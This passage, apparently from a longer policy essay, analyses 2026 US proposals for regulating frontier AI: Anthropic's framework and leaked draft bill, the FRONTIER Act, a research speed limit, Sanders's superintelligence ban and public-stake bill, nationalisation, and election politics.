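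CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 and signed the state's transparency law in 2025. By September 2026 he had gone further, ordering the state to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

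### Testing models like aircraft

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough, because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the risks had arrived. He wanted regulation to resemble the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Anthropic (2026) published the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside evaluators would assess four risks:

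- biological weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control;
- automated research that could make the other three worse.

The framework goes well beyond the laws of 2025, but it is weaker than the aviation rules it is compared to. The FAA must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Under the framework, a company could release a model unless a government agency found a violation, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluator's finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the company, forbid further releases until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also offered lawmakers ways to limit the agency's discretion, such as letting it act only through the courts or barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

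Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the CEO's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release.

The main bill in the House was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new under secretary of commerce license private organisations to assess the largest developers. They would judge whether a developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected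 benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This test resembles Jones's reasoning about AI and has the same difficulty, because two assessors who agree on every fact could still disagree about how much extra wealth is worth.

The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold. Officials could raise that figure but not lower it, so they could not tighten the rule as algorithms improved. The timetable is also slow, given Amodei's fear that AI agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, and developers would have at least a year after the bill became law to publish their safety plans.

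### The draft that leaked

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency or official could suspend a model. A danger 6 to 12 months away might not count as imminent, so the bill might not have covered the threat that led Amodei to call for a slower pace.

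In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. That second concern is reasonable, since in June the department had forced Fable 5 offline within hours by sending a letter. Hashim also objected that evaluators could certify themselves. A lawyer at LawAI, a legal research group, expected that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

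Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because it was still working out whether ideas such as pacing could become law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that nobody opens with a perfect bill, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered this one as a starting point. The June framework had listed court approval as one option among several and had suggested licensing evaluators, but in private the company had offered Congress the option that constrained it least.

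Amodei's principles of 30 November were much stricter. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes them. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could use a defined process to block training and internal use as well as release. Embedded evaluators would be compulsory, and the law would limit both recursive self-improvement and the general rate of progress.

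| | Who checks the model | What the government could stop | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws of 2025 | Mainly the company | Nothing | None |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Outside evaluators, possibly a government agency | Release and, in extreme cases, continued use | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | Release or use, if a court agrees that the danger is imminent | None |
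| Amodei's principles, November | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Training, internal use and release | A wait before new models do AI research; thresholds for capability |

Only the November version covers the period before release, but it is also the only one not yet in legal language. Much can be lost when a company turns its principles into a bill, as the October draft showed.

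### How much would a speed limit slow things down?

The speed limit is a waiting period during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Parekh reports that Amodei proposed that the law set this period at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself.

Researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose the new model would let them work *r* times as fast. In a wait of *w* days, they do what would have taken *w*/*r* days with the new model, so the next generation arrives *w*(1 − 1/*r*) days late.

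| How much faster research goes with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4 times | 11 days | 45 days | 68 days |

An advantage of the rule is that it burdens developers little when AI contributes little to research, and more as AI's contribution grows. But the delays are short. If each generation arrived a month late, it would take 12 generations to gain a year, the lower end of what Amodei wanted. A developer could also improve its models in many small steps and argue that none was *significantly* more capable. Inspectors would need to know which model did which research, and only someone inside the company could find out.

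Amodei's broader limit on progress might do more. It would block the training or release of models above set levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. The delay would depend on how quickly safety research advanced, so nobody can calculate its length beforehand.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares that day therefore knew about this delay as well as the pause in releases, and the price still rose by about 8 per cent in early trading. The rise is better evidence that investors will tolerate waiting than it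 would have been if Anthropic had only paused releases, although six weeks is a small part of a year or two.

The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Anthropic's wait had not slowed Google DeepMind, which is why Amodei wants a law. He wrote that if one company defected, that would be enough to put the public at risk. To keep China from catching up, he would also tighten controls on chips, stop Chinese developers from using data centres remotely, and improve protection against theft and distillation.

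### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wanted to stop the work altogether. On 3 September he became the first prominent American politician to call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill on 23 September. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gives its main terms:

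- It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- It would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.
- After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems.
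- Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Researchers and engineers at AI companies endorsed the bill, among them a member of OpenAI's safety staff.

A system would be illegal if it met either half of the definition. "Exceeds human cognitive ability" doesn't specify which humans or which tasks, and software already beats everyone at chess. A court would probably read the phrase as meaning general ability, but American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they prohibit. The other half depends on what a system could do, and a developer may not learn that until it has already broken the law by building the system.

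Read literally, the ban rules out any supervised project that ends in superintelligence, even a slow one. It allows supervised work on AI below that level. The ban is "permanent" only in that it has no expiry date, so a later Congress could repeal it with an ordinary law. In practice, it would work like a licence that only Congress can grant, much as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred civilian licences until a report had gone to Congress. By the time of a repeal, the new department would have had years to train inspectors and learn how advanced models fail.

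Someone who wants superintelligence built carefully could therefore support the bill as a first stage. They would risk Congress never returning to the subject, even if researchers solved the safety problems. Similar neglect kept federally funded research into in vitro fertilisation blocked.

Companies usually benefit when a regulator is slow to write its rules, because they can carry on in the meantime. Under this bill's temporary pause, they could not resume until the rules existed, so they would press the department to finish quickly. That might get the department staffed and working within months, but the department would also be under pressure to accept weak rules.

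Sanders said his legislation would direct the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide. Without such an agreement, a permanent American ban would stay in force even after the United States lost any lead it had. The ban would also rule out the largest profits that investors in AI companies hope for, which makes it much harder to pass than the bans on cloning babies.

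### Half the shares

In June Sanders had introduced a separate bill to give the public a 50 per cent stake in the largest AI companies. A one-time tax on their stock would finance a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund owned by the state. The bill addresses Hibbard's worry that the wealth from automation would go to the owners of the machines. At Anthropic's November valuation, half of that company would be worth $750 billion.

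The stake would also give the government a larger financial interest in fast development. American companies pay 21 per cent of their profits in federal tax. If a company paid out all its after-tax profit and the fund owned half the shares, the government would receive another 39.5 per cent, for a total of 60.5 per cent, nearly three times what it receives from tax alone.

Suppose a delay would cost the companies $200 billion in profits, and officials consider a catastrophe as bad as losing $10 trillion. If the government owned no shares in the companies, it would lose $42 billion in tax. Officials who considered only the budget and the danger would then accept the delay if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.42 percentage points. If the government owned half the shares, it would lose $121 billion, and the delay would have to cut the risk by more than 1.21 points.

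Supporters of the stake can reasonably reply that somebody loses the $200 billion in either case. Officials who counted shareholders' losses along with the government's would require a cut of 2 points whoever owned the shares, so on this view the stake only makes the government notice a loss it should have considered anyway. But officials would probably give the money too much weight, because the dividends would appear in each year's budget and the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would not.

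Voters might do the same. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and the candidate who won the 2018 governor's race had promised larger payments. If Americans received a similar dividend from AI companies, some who now want AI to slow down might change their minds. Private shareholders, however, would have only half as much to lose from a delay, so they might oppose it less once they had lost the fight over the tax.

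Owning half of a company's shares would not necessarily give the fund control. A fund with half of Anthropic's ordinary shares, for example, would have only about a quarter of the votes on most matters because of the founders' special share. Sanders would need to change such arrangements by law or combine the stake with licensing.

Republicans have been more open to government stakes in companies than their usual views would suggest. In June 2025 the Trump administration obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which pays no dividend but allows the president to veto decisions such as closing certain plants. Two months later it took about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel, but agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. For anyone who wants superintelligence built slowly, the steel arrangement is the better example to follow, because it would let the government stop the work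 and give it no financial reason to speed it up.

### Nationalisation and the power of the state

The journalist Spencer Ackerman has argued for nationalising AI companies outright. David Sacks and Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation of technology, object to the power this would give the state.

Full ownership would solve some problems that a half stake leaves. Officials could stop a training run as owners, without a licensing law, and no private shareholders would remain to press for speed. It would also be very expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and Anthropic and OpenAI together were worth about $2.75 trillion at their autumn valuations. A tax that took half a company's stock would probably face a court challenge on the same grounds.

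The objection to public ownership based on state power is strong. If the government had owned Anthropic in February, the Pentagon could have removed the limits on military use of Claude without asking anyone.

Defenders of nationalisation can reply that private ownership concentrates power too, since voters can't remove the founders who control Anthropic. They can also point out that the government already has much of this power and uses it crudely. The order that took Fable 5 offline relied on a doubtful reading of export law, whereas Congress could write a nationalisation law with clear limits and court review.

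These replies show that private control is also dangerous, but they don't make state control safe. A government that owned the companies would supervise itself, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors. Under licensing, the regulator can deny the owner a license and the owner can sue the regulator, so each limits what the other can do.

### Campaign money and a new majority

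Both sides of the argument over regulation spent money on politics. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a campaign fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports candidates from both parties who prefer light national rules to differing state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for his company's legislative proposals.

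These sums are tiny for the AI industry, though large for politics. A tenth of Anthropic's value is more than a thousand times Leading the Future's initial funding. Investors who feared a strict law could afford to spend far more.

In the midterm elections of 3 November, the Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate, and they will take control in January. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Newsweek that voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". She may be right, but far more voters named the economy as the most important issue. A spokesperson for the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be "a top priority of the new Democratic majority".

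Stanton also quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a strict law would need many Republican votes. Cohen thinks a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely. Parthasarathy is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen how their inaction hurt them.

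The outgoing Congress has done little about AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The day before, the House had passed a bill requiring state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. That vote was probably easier because electricity prices are a familiar issue and it is obvious who is hurt when they rise. On 30 November, AI legislation was still largely stalled. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

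Attempts to override state AI laws had not passed Congress either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 he was still urging Congress to replace them, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

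Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have overridden state laws for three years. In exchange, it would have introduced federal audits of the leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also aimed to set uniform national standards.

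In June, Anthropic said publicly that Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passed a federal law at least as strict as the strongest measures in the company's framework. Its October draft would have overridden some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting in return for much weaker federal powers. After the draft leaked, the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

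A Democratic Congress is unlikely to override state AI laws without getting strong federal rules in return, and Trump is unlikely to sign them. If neither side compromises, state laws will remain the main binding safety rules for American frontier developers until at least January 2029, when his term ends.
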